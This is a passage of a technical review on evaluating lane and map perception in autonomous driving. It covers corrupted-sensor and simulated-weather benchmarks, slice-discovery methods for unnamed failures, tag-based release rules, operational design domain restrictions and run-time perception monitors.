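Success rates in the changed scenes fell by 22.8% on average across seven driving models. TF++, which uses a camera and lidar, succeeded on 61.1% of routes, down from 78.5%. PlanT 2.0, which receives the true positions of objects from the simulator, fell from 85.0% to 58.0%. Poor perception can't explain PlanT's failures, so a lower driving score in a changed scene doesn't prove that the network failed to detect something.

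As a control, the benchmark also includes a planner that follows hand-written rules and receives information directly from the simulator. It succeeded on 97.0% of the ordinary routes and 95.3% of the changed ones, so the changed routes were still drivable. Lane tests need a similar control, because a low score means little if the simulated glare has erased every clue to where the lane runs.

One scenario is close to a lane-perception test. A wall blocks the road, and in four of the scenario's five versions the wall has a full-size picture of a road on it. The combined score of the four best models fell from about 100 to zero, and several planned a path along the printed road.

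Relative changes can make a weak model look better than it is. TCP's driving score fell by only 0.8%, from 24.7 to 24.5, because it was already low. Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that their results apply directly to real roads.

### Degraded cameras and lidar

Corrupting recorded sensor data changes the test condition but keeps the real roads and labels. *Is Your HD Map Constructor Reliable under Sensor Corruptions?* (2024) introduced MapBench, which applies this method to online map models that use cameras or lidar. MapBench reports each model's corruption error, which compares its errors with those of a baseline model, and its resilience rate, which is the share of its accuracy on clean data that it keeps on corrupted data.

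Hao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters for Robust Multi-Sensor HD Map Construction?*, extended the method to models that combine the two sensors. They applied 13 corruptions to the nuScenes validation set, each at three levels of severity. Two affect only the cameras, two only the lidar and nine affect both. Their measure of retention is:

resilience score = average mAP over the three levels / mAP on clean data

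The table shows some results for two models, MapTR and HIMap, with and without RoboMap, the paper's remedy. Part of RoboMap is to drop the features from one sensor at random during training, so that the network learns to work without them.

| Test | MapTR | MapTR + remedy | HIMap | HIMap + remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mAP on clean data | 62.5 | 71.5 | 74.3 | 77.0 |
| Kept after camera failure | 78.7% | 93.5% | 63.4% | 93.2% |
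| Kept in fog | 67.9% | 69.2% | 75.6% | 76.7% |
| Kept in snow | 19.6% | 23.8% | 23.8% | 30.4% |
| Kept with sensors misaligned in space | 69.1% | 63.0% | 77.3% | 72.3% |
| Average kept, all 13 tests | 69.5% | 79.1% | 67.7% | 82.0% |

The remedy improved average retention by about 10 and 14 points, but it helped little in fog and reduced retention under misalignment. Six of the 13 tests include a camera failure or lost camera frames, and those six account for 88% of MapTR's gain, so the average is of little use to a team worried about snow.

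A model can also have higher retention and still make the worse map. Without the remedy, MapTR kept a slightly larger share of its accuracy than HIMap, but multiplying retention by clean mAP gives an average mAP under corruption of 43 for MapTR and 50 for HIMap. The team should report both retention and mAP under corruption.

Some of the retained accuracy may come from memory of the training roads. Kim and colleagues avoided this by blanking cameras on roads separate from those used in training. MapTracker, which uses only cameras, fell from an mAP of 40.3 to 23.0 without the front camera, 10.8 without the three front cameras and 0.1 without any. ReSMap also uses satellite images, and one version scored 54.9 with all cameras and 32.9 with none. Another version scored lower with all cameras (47.3) but higher with none (40.1), so the ranking on clean data didn't predict which version would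 perform better in a complete camera failure.

A blank camera image is much the same whether a fault or a program produces it, but artificial snow is harder to make realistic. Hao and colleagues did not compare their snow with real snow, so a retention of 20% shows only that the models are sensitive to their simulated snow, which may be harsher or milder than a real snowfall.

### Generated snow, fog and darkness

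*HG-Lane* redraws ordinary CULane frames to show bad weather or poor light, using a diffusion model, which creates an image by removing noise step by step. A map of the edges and labelled lane lines guides the model, so the original labels should still fit. For night and dusk, a second stage adjusts the lighting. The benchmark has 30,000 images, with 5,000 real frames in normal conditions and 5,000 generated ones for each of five other conditions.

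The paper trained the lane detector CLRNet on three sets of images. The table gives F1 on 1,000 test images per condition.

| Training images | Normal | Snow | Rain | Fog | Night | Dusk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,500 normal | 83.0 | 46.1 | 70.3 | 58.5 | 70.1 | 80.0 |
| 21,000 normal | 87.3 | 51.8 | 71.5 | 58.3 | 62.7 | 75.6 |
| 21,000 across all six conditions | 91.6 | 84.9 | 85.3 | 85.4 | 91.6 | 92.0 |

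Adding more images of normal conditions raised the score in those conditions but lowered the night score by more than seven points. Adding generated images raised every score. The night result is suspiciously good because the detector scored the same at night as in normal conditions. On CULane's real test images, CLRNet scored about 18 points lower at night, even though CULane includes night scenes.

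One explanation is that the training and test images come from the same generator, so the detector can learn its style. The generator may also keep lane lines clearer than real darkness or snow would, because the edge map marks where they go. *HG-Lane* suggests generating several versions of an image and choosing among them partly by F1. In a test set, this would tend to remove the images on which detectors perform poorly.

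The gain on normal images is better evidence because those images are real photographs. The test is fair only if the training set contains no altered versions of test frames.

### Artificial rain on a test track

A test track exposes real sensors to real water or light. Jtown, a Japanese facility, has equipment for rain, fog, sunlight and street lighting, and can produce rain of 30, 50 or 80 millimetres an hour. But the equipment's setting is a poor indicator of the rain that reaches a sensor.

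*From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured rainfall at 45 points in an area 2.4 metres wide and 7.2 metres long, under three nozzles set to "drizzle". Average rainfall on five parallel paths along the lane ranged from 6.4 to 15.8 millimetres an hour. Under the PAS 1883 classes, a car would meet moderate rain on one path and heavy rain on another at the same nozzle setting.

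Other facilities have similar errors. Xia and colleagues cite measurements from two European sites, where a setting of 50 mm/h produced average rainfall of about 31 mm/h at CARISSMA and 39 mm/h at PAVIN. Two teams could therefore both report results for "50 mm/h" after testing in quite different rain.

The drops can also be unrealistic even when the amount of water is right. In natural rain, larger drops fall faster. The artificial rain contained many small, slow drops, which scatter light differently. In an earlier lidar study that Xia and colleagues describe, a target became easier to detect again when the rain setting rose to 120 millimetres an hour. The researchers in that study attributed this to a change of nozzles, which altered the drops and where they fell.

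Xia and colleagues propose judging the whole path a sensor looks along. They compare the sizes and speeds of drops at each point with natural rain of the same intensity, using more than 10,000 one-minute samples from Zhengzhou, China. Each point gets a realism score, w, which determines how much its measured rainfall, R, counts:

equivalent rainfall = sum of (w × R) / sum of w

They add an uncertainty range, which widens if the rainfall varies along the path, the drops are unrealistic or a lidar responds differently than in natural rain. One of the two paths they recommend is equivalent to rainfall of 11.5 ± 0.3 millimetres an hour. The range is wider for a wetter path, at 13.2 ± 1.8 millimetres an hour, because its drops and its effect on the lidar were less realistic.

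The lidar check used a dummy 20 metres away and did not involve lane detection. For lane lines, a team would need to compare the contrast between wet paint and wet road in both artificial and natural rain. The reference data stop at 20 millimetres of rain an hour, so they cannot be used to validate tests in heavier rain.

### How far simulated errors match real ones

Zhang and colleagues tested how well lane detection carries over between real and simulated images. They trained LaneATT on three real datasets, including LLAMAS, whose labels come from maps, and tested each version on real images and on LanEvil++. They then trained each version further on simulated images and tested it again. The table gives the F1 scores.

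| Real training data | Real test set | LanEvil++ | LanEvil++ after simulated training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TuSimple | 96.8 | 48.3 | 62.9 |
| CULane | 76.7 | 56.0 | 68.4 |
| LLAMAS | 93.7 | 58.3 | 67.0 |

Scores on LanEvil++ are 21 to 48 points lower than on the real test sets. Further training on simulated images recovered 9 to 15 points, so the unfamiliar look of the simulation accounts for part of the gap. The rest probably comes from the illusions and harder roads.

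In the other direction, LaneATT trained only on simulated images and tested on real roads scored within 5 to 8 points of the versions trained on real images, so simulated images can clearly teach a network a good deal about real lanes. But neither test shows whether a simulated shadow causes the same errors as a real one, because neither includes a real road with and without the shadow. The team also had 100 people rate images for naturalness. Simulated images scored 3.89 out of 5 and real ones 3.98, but an image that looks natural to a person can still affect a network differently than a real one would.

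Driving results depend on the vehicle as well as the images. Beck, Huff and Chakraborty (2024), in *Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety Using Multiple Simulation Modalities*, ran OpenPilot on images from CARLA, first with a simulated car and then with a real Toyota RAV4 on rollers. When approaching a stopped vehicle in the simulated world, the RAV4 had many collisions or near-collisions that the simulated car did not. A team that tested only in software would have missed this danger.

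They also moved the simulated car along one fixed path and changed only the weather or light. This separates the network's errors from the effects of its own steering. Across eight combinations of driving conditions and lead vehicle, the lane deviation that the network predicted on the fixed path correlated at 0.93 with the RAV4's actual deviation. Fixed-path replays may therefore be enough to rank conditions before testing with a vehicle, although eight averages are a small sample.

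Glare increased the RAV4's distance from the lane centre when it followed another car, but it also produced the safest stops, which Beck and colleagues could not explain. In a separate test of 333 sun positions, the network's distance estimates were worst with the sun behind and to the right, apparently because roadside pillars cast shadows across the road. Changing the sun's position had changed both glare and shadow, and removing the pillars would separate their effects.

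### Checks before relying on a simulated result

A team should first rebuild some real road segments in the simulator under ordinary conditions and compare the network's recall on the real and simulated versions. If recall is much lower on the simulated road in clear weather, a further drop in simulated glare may be weak evidence of how real glare affects the network. The team should also check that a human can mark the lanes in the altered images, because otherwise the test may be impossible for any camera-based system.

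Next, the team should measure the condition itself. For rain, this means the amount of water and the drops along the camera's line of sight, and for glare, the brightness of the image and the contrast of the paint. The team should also test each condition at several levels. In the fixed-path tests, fog had little effect up to about 40% of the simulator's maximum, but distance estimates steadily worsened beyond that, so a single test at 30% would have suggested that fog was harmless.

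The most important check uses a small set of real pairs. Suppose a network finds the exit lane at 40 exits in ordinary light, both on the road and in simulation, then misses 12 of them in real glare and 12 in simulated glare. The number of misses is the same, but the network may be failing at different exits in simulation than on the road.

| | Missed in both | Found in both | Agreement | Kappa |
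|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful simulation | 10 | 26 | 90% | 0.76 |
| Poor simulation | 4 | 20 | 60% | 0.05 |

If the failures were unrelated, about 3.6 exits (12 × 12 / 40) would appear in both lists by chance. Four shared failures are therefore almost no evidence that the simulation reproduces the cause. With ten, the team could reasonably use simulation for similar exits that it has not recorded in glare. For claims about steering, the team should make the same comparison with a real vehicle's path.

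A simulation that passes these checks for low sun at motorway exits may still fail them for rain or city streets. The team should also keep the real pairs out of training and repeat the comparison when the network changes. Training on simulated glare can raise the score in simulated glare without helping on the road, and the team could detect this only by testing on the real pairs.

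## Finding failures that no tag names

Every test described so far starts from a list of conditions. Even in simulation, someone has to decide which condition to change. A network might fail on tar seams, the strips of sealant that road crews pour over cracks in asphalt, but per-tag scores won't reveal this if nobody thought to list them. Researchers have therefore developed slice discovery methods, which search a network's errors for groups of images that it handles poorly and that nobody has named yet. A slice is a set of images with something in common.

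### From errors to a named group

Most methods follow roughly the same steps:

1. Run the network on labelled test data and record its errors.
2. Use a second network, or the inner layers of the first, to turn each image into a vector (a list of numbers), so that similar images get similar vectors.
3. Group images that resemble each other in both content and error.
4. Describe in words what the images in each group share.
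5. Collect new images that fit the description and measure the score on them.

Reading through the worst errors is less useful. *The Spotlight* (d'Eon et al., 2021) sorted product reviews by a text classifier's error and found that the worst cases were almost all mislabeled.

Their method takes its vectors from the last hidden layer of the network under test and looks for the region with the highest average error. Each image gets a weight that depends on its distance from the region's centre:

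weight = max(1 − τ × distance², 0)

A larger τ makes the region smaller. A program adjusts the centre and τ to maximise the weighted average error, while keeping the total weight above a minimum so that the region can't shrink to a few high-error images. For image models, d'Eon and colleagues set the minimum at 2% of the data, because much smaller regions showed no common theme. In a test set of 10,000 segments, the region would need at least 200, so 30 segments that share a weakness would be mixed with many unrelated ones.

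Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, use vectors from CLIP, which places images and phrases in the same space. Domino assumes that each cluster has its own typical vectors, correct answers and network answers. It measures how well an image fits a cluster as:

fit = P(cluster) × P(vector | cluster) × [P(correct answer | cluster) × P(network's answer | cluster)]^γ

With γ at zero, Domino clusters images by their content alone. A very high γ could put every missed lane in one cluster, whatever the road looked like. To describe a cluster, Domino averages its vectors, subtracts the average for the most common class in it, and picks the phrase closest to the result from a list of thousands.

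### How often the methods find a known weakness

Researchers can test such a method only on weaknesses they already know about. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each, they created a group of examples on which the model did poorly, for instance by making one kind of image rare in the training data or giving some images wrong labels. Domino identified 36% of these groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, the first phrase it chose to describe a group was the group's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of weakness.

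The usual measure of success is precision-at-10, which is the share of the ten best-fitting images in a discovered group that belong to the known weak group. If seven of the ten show tar seams, precision-at-10 for tar seams is 0.7. Ten good examples may be enough for a person to name the group, but the measure ignores the group's other images. A group of 500 images whose ten best-fitting images show tar seams would get a perfect score, whatever the other 490 show. *CB-SLICE* (2026), which compares a newer method with Domino and Spotlight, also measures how much of the whole discovered group comes from the known one.

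Gannamaneni and colleagues show how vague a group can be, using a classifier that sometimes failed to recognise people in portraits, especially people wearing hats. Domino's top group contained 64% of the misses, so it was not much more specific than a list of every error. Spotlight's top group was narrower, with 33% of the misses, but Spotlight doesn't provide descriptions, and the researchers found it hard to tell what the images had in common.

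Their own method searches combinations of attributes from a fixed list, so every group comes with a description. In one group it found in driving images from BDD100K, containing 14% of the pedestrians, the error rate was 22%, compared with about 6% overall. The weak groups it found there often involved occlusion, clothing colour or skin colour. The method can find unexpected combinations, but only of attributes on the list.

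### Language models that propose descriptions

Newer methods use language models to extend the list. *HiBug2* (2025) generates attributes suited to the task and searches for combinations with many errors. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses whole statements instead, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A language model generates some statements from general knowledge and others from descriptions of sample images. A vision-language model then scores how well each object fits a statement, and the method keeps the statement if errors become more common as the score rises.

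The researchers tested both methods on about 12,000 images, including 3,769 from the KITTI driving dataset. Experts had defined 21 weak groups for object detectors in these images.

| Measure | HiBug2 | GH-ESD |
|---|---|---|
| Groups proposed | 3,666 | 102 |
| Proposed groups related to a known one | 36% | 74% |
| Known groups found | 71% | 90% |
| Precision-at-10 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

A language model judged which groups were related, so the middle two rows are approximate. The test was easier than real data because Zhang and colleagues replaced all detector errors outside the 21 groups with correct answers.

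Most of GH-ESD's success came from a language model's general knowledge. Statements based on that knowledge alone had a precision-at-10 of 0.62, compared with 0.21 for statements based on the images alone. This is a concern for finding unlisted failures, because the model's general knowledge probably covers much the same conditions as a careful tag list.

*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) clusters detection errors using one crop of the object and another twice as large, which takes in the surroundings. A missed lane line fills only a small part of the full image, so a lane team could similarly crop the strip of road around it. Six driver-assistance specialists tried VISLIX on everyday photographs, and one noticed a dense cluster of people with horses that the algorithm had not marked as a group.

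Another specialist suspected that snow caused a car detector to miss cars, and searched its errors for snow. The system reported a recall of 0.27 for the resulting group, or three cars found and eight missed. But the search covered only errors, and the system added correct detections only if they looked similar to those errors, so the result is very weak evidence of how often the detector misses cars in snow.

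Other methods start from driving failures. *CorrectAD* (2025) examines cases where an end-to-end model's planned path would lead to a collision. Experts describe the causes, a language model extracts keywords, a program clusters them, and the language model summarises each cluster. Because only collisions count as failures, the method would miss many errors at exits, where a path can drift into the wrong lane without hitting anything.

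In *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) use a vision-language model to explain each failure from the frames around it, and a second model to sort the explanations into categories. They applied this to dashcam videos of crashes, but had no large set of expert labels to check the categories against. On kitchen-robot failures, which experts had labelled, the explanations agreed with the experts' in 76% of simulated cases and 57% of real ones. Newer models would probably do better, but a wrong explanation can still put a failure in the wrong category.

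### Why a convincing group can be wrong

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested whether discovered groups give people correct ideas about a model in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023). They showed groups of 20 images to 15 students with machine-learning experience and asked them to describe where an object-recognition model failed. Some groups came from Domino, some from a similar method called PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of errors.

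The researchers then looked for images that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if this accuracy was at least 20 points below the model's accuracy on that type of object in general. Of 180 descriptions, 136 had enough matching images to test.

| Source of the images | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
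| Random errors | 35% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. The matching images came from the same test set as the groups, so they could include errors the participants had already seen. This may have made some descriptions look more accurate than they were.

A description that fitted more of the images was no more likely to be correct. Among descriptions from Domino and PlaneSpot that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions from those methods. People also interpreted the same images differently, and the three people who saw each group all gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups.

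Johnson and colleagues suggest that the methods mislead people by selecting for errors. Suppose a network misses the lane in 10% of all segments, including 10% of the 400 segments with a concrete barrier. A clustering program could return 20 of the 40 missed segments with barriers. Every image would show a barrier, although barriers don't make the network more likely to miss the lane. The team would discover this only by including the 360 segments with barriers where the network found the lane.

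### Rules from scene programs

A simulator records what is in each scene, so a team can search for the causes of failure without interpreting images. *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging Neural Network Based Object Detectors* (Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2019) describes scenes in Scenic, a programming language for setting the range of each feature. The features include the time of day, the weather and the position, model and colour of each car. The video game Grand Theft Auto V turns the scenes into images.

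The researchers ran a car detector on 950 images for each of four scenarios and marked each image as a success or a failure. They then used two rule-finding algorithms, each in two versions, to search for combinations of features that predicted failure. They added each rule to the scene program, generated 500 new images and measured the failure rate again. The table shows the best result for each scenario.

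| Scenario | Failures, original program | Failures, with the rule | Part of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car intruding on a traffic island | 34.7% | 87.2% | One car model, within 8.84 m |
| One car hiding another | 27.7% | 44.9% | First car within 11.3 m |
| Cars merging, sun ahead | 38.3% | 83.4% | No later than 8 a.m., "neutral" weather |
| Car cutting in | 10.4% | 57.3% | Three car models, certain colours |

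This is better evidence than a cluster of old errors, because the rules predicted failures in new images. However, the rules' recall of failures in the original test images was very low, and in some cases zero. The fourth rule is also extremely narrow, and the four versions of the search gave failure rates from 9.9% to 57.3% in that scenario.

A lane team could use the same approach to vary the sun's height, the water on the road and the spacing of tar seams. But a rule can use only features in the program, so someone still has to think to include the seams. Kim and colleagues also used game images and a fixed camera position in each scenario, so a team would have to confirm any rule on real roads.

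### Signs of failure in unlabelled driving

Clustering usually requires labelled recordings, but a fleet records far more driving than people can label. Teams can search the unlabelled recordings for events that suggest a perception error.

| Event | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The driver takes over | Errors that worried the driver | Errors the driver didn't notice, and conditions where drivers turn the system off |
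| Two sensors disagree | For example, a lane line beyond a curb that lidar detects | Errors that both sensors share |
| Successive frames disagree | Lines that jump or disappear | Lines that are wrong in every frame |
| Live output differs from a later reconstruction | Distant lines that prove wrong when the car reaches them | Errors that the reconstruction repeats |

Drivers take over for many reasons, such as to leave at an exit that the system hadn't planned to take. The perception error, if there was one, usually comes before the takeover, so reviewers should watch the seconds before it. Hard braking is another common trigger for review, but Guillen-Perez points out that such triggers can flag a whole recording because of one brief event.

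Software that compares successive frames has to correct for the car's movement. At 30 metres per second and 20 frames per second, the car travels 1.5 metres between frames, so the software has to shift the earlier lines by that distance before comparing them. Otherwise a steady stop line would seem to jump.

An offline reconstruction can use information recorded after the live network made its prediction. The live network has to place a line 60 metres ahead using a few pixels, but two seconds later the car is beside that part of the line and sees it up close. Software can combine these close views into a map of the road and compare the map with the earlier live output. The labels for SparseLaneSTP's own dataset came from a similar process.

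The reconstruction is a weak check if it uses the same network, because a network that mistakes a wet tar seam for a lane line at close range will repeat the mistake in the reconstruction. A reconstruction from a dry day could expose the error if nobody has repainted the road in between. In all four cases, a person has to check a sample of the events to find out which source was wrong. The team can then cluster the confirmed errors as it would errors on labelled data.

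### From a cluster to a tag

Suppose a clustering program returns 40 segments in which the network missed the right-hand lane line. In 31 of them, shiny strips of tar run along a wet road under a clear sky. An engineer proposes the tag "tar seams after rain", suspecting that the wet tar reflects the sky and looks like paint. But roads with many tar seams also tend to have worn paint, and either the worn paint or the water alone might cause the misses.

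The team first defines the tag. A segment gets it if a sealed crack runs lengthwise inside the lane for at least 10 metres, the road is visibly wet and no rain is falling. The team then records new drives on other roads, and annotators apply the tag without seeing the network's output. They tag 60 segments, each in a different place.

For comparison, the team records the same 60 places when dry, along with 60 wet places that have similarly worn paint but no seams. It decides in advance to keep the tag only if seams raise the miss rate on wet roads by at least 15 percentage points. The table gives three possible outcomes, with the number of segments out of 60 in which the network misses the line.

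| Outcome | Seams, wet | Seams, dry | No seams, wet | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seams and water together | 24 (40%) | 6 (10%) | 7 (12%) | Add the tag |
| Water alone | 22 (37%) | 6 (10%) | 20 (33%) | Use a "wet road" tag |
| No clear effect | 8 (13%) | 6 (10%) | 7 (12%) | Drop the proposal |

In the first outcome, seams raise the miss rate on wet roads by 28 points, with a 95% margin of about 15 points. The miss rate is 40%, lower than the 100% in the original cluster, because the new segments include some where the network succeeds. In the last outcome, the difference is 2 points with a margin of 12 points, so the whole interval lies below the 15-point limit. If the interval had included both zero and 15, the team would have needed more segments to decide. A team that checks many proposed tags also has to allow for false alarms.

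### What no search can show

No method can show that every weakness has been found. A condition absent from the recordings produces no errors to cluster, and if the vectors don't capture tar seams, failures on tar seams will be scattered among other groups. Wrong labels can hide errors too. Using several methods helps, but they may miss the same failures if they rely on the same recordings or on CLIP. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their generated statements may be incomplete, and Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a tool like Domino could give its users a false sense of security.

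A team can still make a rough estimate of how often new kinds of failure will appear. The Good-Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, uses the number of failures that are the only one of their kind so far:

chance that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ one-of-a-kind failures / all failures

If 14 of 200 failures resemble no other, about 7% of the next failures should be of a new kind. The estimate covers only failures that the team can detect, and it assumes that future driving will resemble past driving. It is least reliable when a vehicle enters a new city or drives through its first winter, which is also when new kinds of failure are most likely.

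## Acting on a weak scenario

Once a team has confirmed that its network performs poorly on scenes with a particular tag, it can improve the system, keep the vehicle out of those conditions, or have the vehicle warn its driver when perception starts to fail. It may need more than one of these, because collecting new data and retraining take time, and vehicles already on the road have the weakness in the meantime.

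How to act on a weak scenario depends mostly on whether a person can find the lanes in the same images and whether the vehicle can get information about the condition in advance.

| Weak tag | Can a person see the lanes? | Can the vehicle know in advance? | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-hand exit | Yes | Yes, from a map | Collect more exits, and route around them until recall improves |
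| Low sun ahead | Sometimes | Yes, from the sun's position | Collect data or change the camera, and restrict operation meanwhile |
| Dense fog | Barely | Roughly, from weather reports | Restrict operation and monitor perception |
| Tar seams after rain | Yes | No | Retrain |

Tar seams leave the fewest options. Ordinary maps don't show them, and a network may label a seam as a lane line with high confidence, in which case a monitor that relies on that confidence would miss the error.

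### Collecting and reweighting data

Rajpurkar and colleagues scored their network by tag to find out where to collect more data. Before sending cars out, a team can estimate how much new data would help. It trains the network on a quarter, a half and all of its existing split segments, and scores each version on new roads. Suppose recall is 0.40 with 250 segments, 0.46 with 500 and 0.52 with 1,000. Each doubling adds six points. At that rate, reaching 0.80 would take nearly five more doublings, for a total of about 25,000 segments, and a team that can't record that many needs another remedy.

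The team can schedule some of the recording. They can also use the formula for the angle between the camera and the sun to find the dates and times when a low sun will be straight ahead at a particular exit. A car can then visit 40 exits at the right times instead of relying on chance to record glare.

Reweighting makes existing segments count more in training. If a tag covers a share s of the training data and each of its segments gets a weight of w, while all others have a weight of 1:

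effective share = w × s / (w × s + 1 − s)

If splits are 2% of the data and get a weight of 5, they make up 9.3% of the training. Reweighting requires no new recordings, but it also adds no new exits, so if all the split segments come from 11 places, the network may just memorise those 11. Ordinary road also falls from 98% of the training to about 91%, which could lower recall there.

Such side effects have already occurred in tests. Extra images of normal conditions lowered CLRNet's night score, and RoboMap made map models less resistant to misaligned sensors. LanEvil++'s training remedy may have caused similar losses despite its average gain. All three tests used artificial conditions, so they are weak evidence of how large the side effects would be on real roads.

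### Adding a map or the surrounding traffic

If the camera can't see the paint, the network needs information from another source. A stored map can supply the position of an exit lane hidden by glare. However, a network that learns to rely on the map may draw the exit in its old position after a road crew has moved it. A team that adds a map should also add a tag for places where the map is out of date, and check that recall there has not fallen.

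Maps also cost money and take time to update, so *TF-Lane* (Xie, Xia and Yang, 2026) uses the surrounding traffic instead. If several cars have just driven through a gap, there is probably a lane there. The module, developed at the carmaker BYD, takes the positions and types of other road users over the previous 20 frames and converts the positions to the car's current coordinates. It keeps up to 30 road users and gives priority to those within a 60-degree sector ahead. The lane network can then use this information along with the camera image.

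| Model | Dataset | Measure | Without traffic | With traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneSegNet | OpenLane-V2 | mAP | 33.0 | 35.0 |
| TopoNet | OpenLane-V2 | Overall score | 41.1 | 42.3 |
| MapTR | nuScenes | mAP | 51.5 | 55.6 |
| MapTRv2 | nuScenes | mAP | 62.2 | 63.5 |

Every model improved overall, but the paper gives no per-tag scores. It illustrates the difficult cases with example images, including a rainy road and an intersection where large vehicles block the view. A few chosen images can't show whether traffic helps more in those conditions than elsewhere, or whether it makes results worse in other conditions.

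In one variant, with a limit of 20 road users instead of 30, LaneSegNet's mAP rose from 32.99 to 34.04 even though its average precision for lane segments fell from 32.75 to 32.05. This mAP averages the scores for lane segments and pedestrian crossings, and a gain of 2.8 points on crossings outweighed the loss on lane segments.

The gain for LaneSegNet also depends on when training stops. Without traffic, the model scored 34.65 after 50 passes through the training data and 32.99 after 60. Xie and colleagues report a gain of 2.0 points after 60 passes, but the gain is 1.0 point when each version is compared at its best, and 0.5 for lane segments.

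In these experiments, the positions of other road users came from the datasets. A real car would have to detect them itself, possibly through the same glare that hides the lane lines. Using traffic positions is therefore more promising when a truck blocks the view than when glare does. They add no information on an empty road, although LaneSegNet kept about two-thirds of its gain when the researchers trained it with traffic positions and tested it without them.

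### A release rule for critical tags

Because a fix for one tag can harm another, a team should set its release rule before it sees the results. The limit on how far recall may fall at splits can be extended to every critical tag, with a separate margin for each. After a paired comparison, the rule is:

release only if, for every critical tag, the lower end of the interval for (new recall − old recall) is above −margin

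The table shows an invented example, in percentage points.

| Critical tag | Change in recall | 95% interval | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split | +12 | +6 to +18 | 3 | Pass |
| Merge | −1 | −2.5 to +0.5 | 3 | Pass |
| Low sun ahead | −1 | −6 to +4 | 5 | Block |
| Shadow | −4 | −6 to −2 | 5 | Block |

The new version is much better at splits, but the team can't release it yet. For low sun, the measured change is small and the interval is too wide, so the team should test more segments. For shadow, recall has clearly fallen, so the model needs more work.

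This rule needs no correction for the number of tags, because a version that is worse by more than the margin on some tag has at most a 2.5% chance of passing that tag's test. But the rule also blocks good versions. Suppose there are eight critical tags, each with enough segments to give an unchanged version an 80% chance of passing. If the tests are independent, the chance of passing all eight is 0.8⁸, or 17%. Raising that to 80% with a 5-point margin takes about 1,500 segments per tag instead of 780, if the two versions' results differ on a quarter of the segments. The list of critical tags should therefore be short.

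Small losses can also add up. If recall at splits falls by two points in each of five releases, every release could pass a check that allows a three-point drop, yet the total loss is ten points. A minimum score for each critical tag, fixed across releases, prevents this.

### How a tagged test set wears out

Each time engineers use a test score to choose between versions, the score becomes a little less reliable. Suppose they try 20 versions to fix splits and test each on the same 40 exits. None of the versions changes the true recall of 0.45, and each score has a standard error of about eight points. If the random errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 0.60 on average. Versions of one network tend to fail at the same exits, which reduces the effect, but with a correlation of 0.5 the best would still score about 0.55, and the team would report a ten-point gain even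 though true recall had not changed.

Engineers also make a test set less reliable by studying the network's failures on it. If they look at the exits the network missed and adjust training until it finds them, recall on the test set will rise faster than recall at other exits.

A team can slow this down by keeping two tagged sets recorded in different places. Engineers use one every day and may look at every failure in it. They use the other only for release decisions, see only whether each tag passed, and record every use. From time to time, the team replaces some of the segments in the release set with new recordings and moves the old ones to the training data.

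To check whether repeated use has made the old test set less reliable, the team can score the old and new versions on fresh recordings. If the new version leads by 12 points at splits in the old set but by only 3 in the fresh one, most of the gain was probably specific to the old set. Fresh recordings are hardest to get for rare tags. If a city has only four left-hand exits and the old set already includes them all, the team would have to record in other cities.

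### Taking a condition out of the ODD

If a team can't soon fix a weakness in a particular condition, it can remove that condition from the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which the system is meant to drive. This works only if the vehicle detects the condition in time.

Fixed road layouts are the easiest scenarios to exclude. The vehicle can look up left-hand exits on a map and plan a route without them. It can also predict a low sun ahead from the time and the direction of the road, although this would exclude cloudy evenings too. Fog and dust are much harder to exclude. If a driver needs ten seconds to take over, a car travelling at 30 metres per second must recognise a fog bank from 300 metres away. If it can recognise the fog only from 100 metres away, the driver gets just over three seconds.

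The vehicle will also miss some cases. If 2% of driving is in glare and the vehicle detects 90% of it, it still spends one hour in 500 in undetected glare. The glare may be worst in those hours, for the same reason that an automatic tagger can miss the most washed-out images.

Developers still need to test perception in conditions they have excluded. Fog can form while a robotaxi is already on the motorway, and with nobody at the wheel, the car has to find the edge of the road to pull over. It needs enough lane perception in fog to stop safely, so "fog" still needs a score, even if the required score is lower.

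A lower speed limit is a milder restriction. In the earlier stopping example, a car at 108 km/h had to detect the lane 99 metres ahead. If glare shortens the detection range to 60 metres, the same calculation gives a maximum speed of about 82 km/h.

### Monitors that predict perception failure

A run-time monitor is software that estimates, while the car is driving, whether its perception is reliable. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) describes the aim as giving the vehicle enough notice to enter a fail-safe mode or hand over to a person. The paper also covers failures in which nothing is broken, such as a network giving a wrong answer for an image unlike its training data.

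Some monitors compare outputs that should agree. Suppose a car detects obstacles separately with a camera and a lidar, and another module merges the results. If the lidar and merged results match but the camera's differ, the simplest explanation is a fault in the camera detector. Antonante and colleagues developed algorithms that look for the smallest set of faults that would explain all the disagreements. They tested several monitors on Baidu's Apollo driving software in a simulator. Some caught failures in obstacle detection early enough to stop the car before a crash, and they typically took less than five milliseconds to run. The method can distinguish more faults when the system has more redundancy. A car with only cameras has fewer independent outputs to compare, and low sun may affect several of them at once.

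Other monitors learn to predict a network's errors. Researchers often give these monitors the network's internal features, the numbers it computes between the image and the output, because they might reveal difficulties that the output doesn't show. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested this on LaneSegNet's lane predictions, comparing monitors that receive internal features with ones that receive only the predicted lanes.

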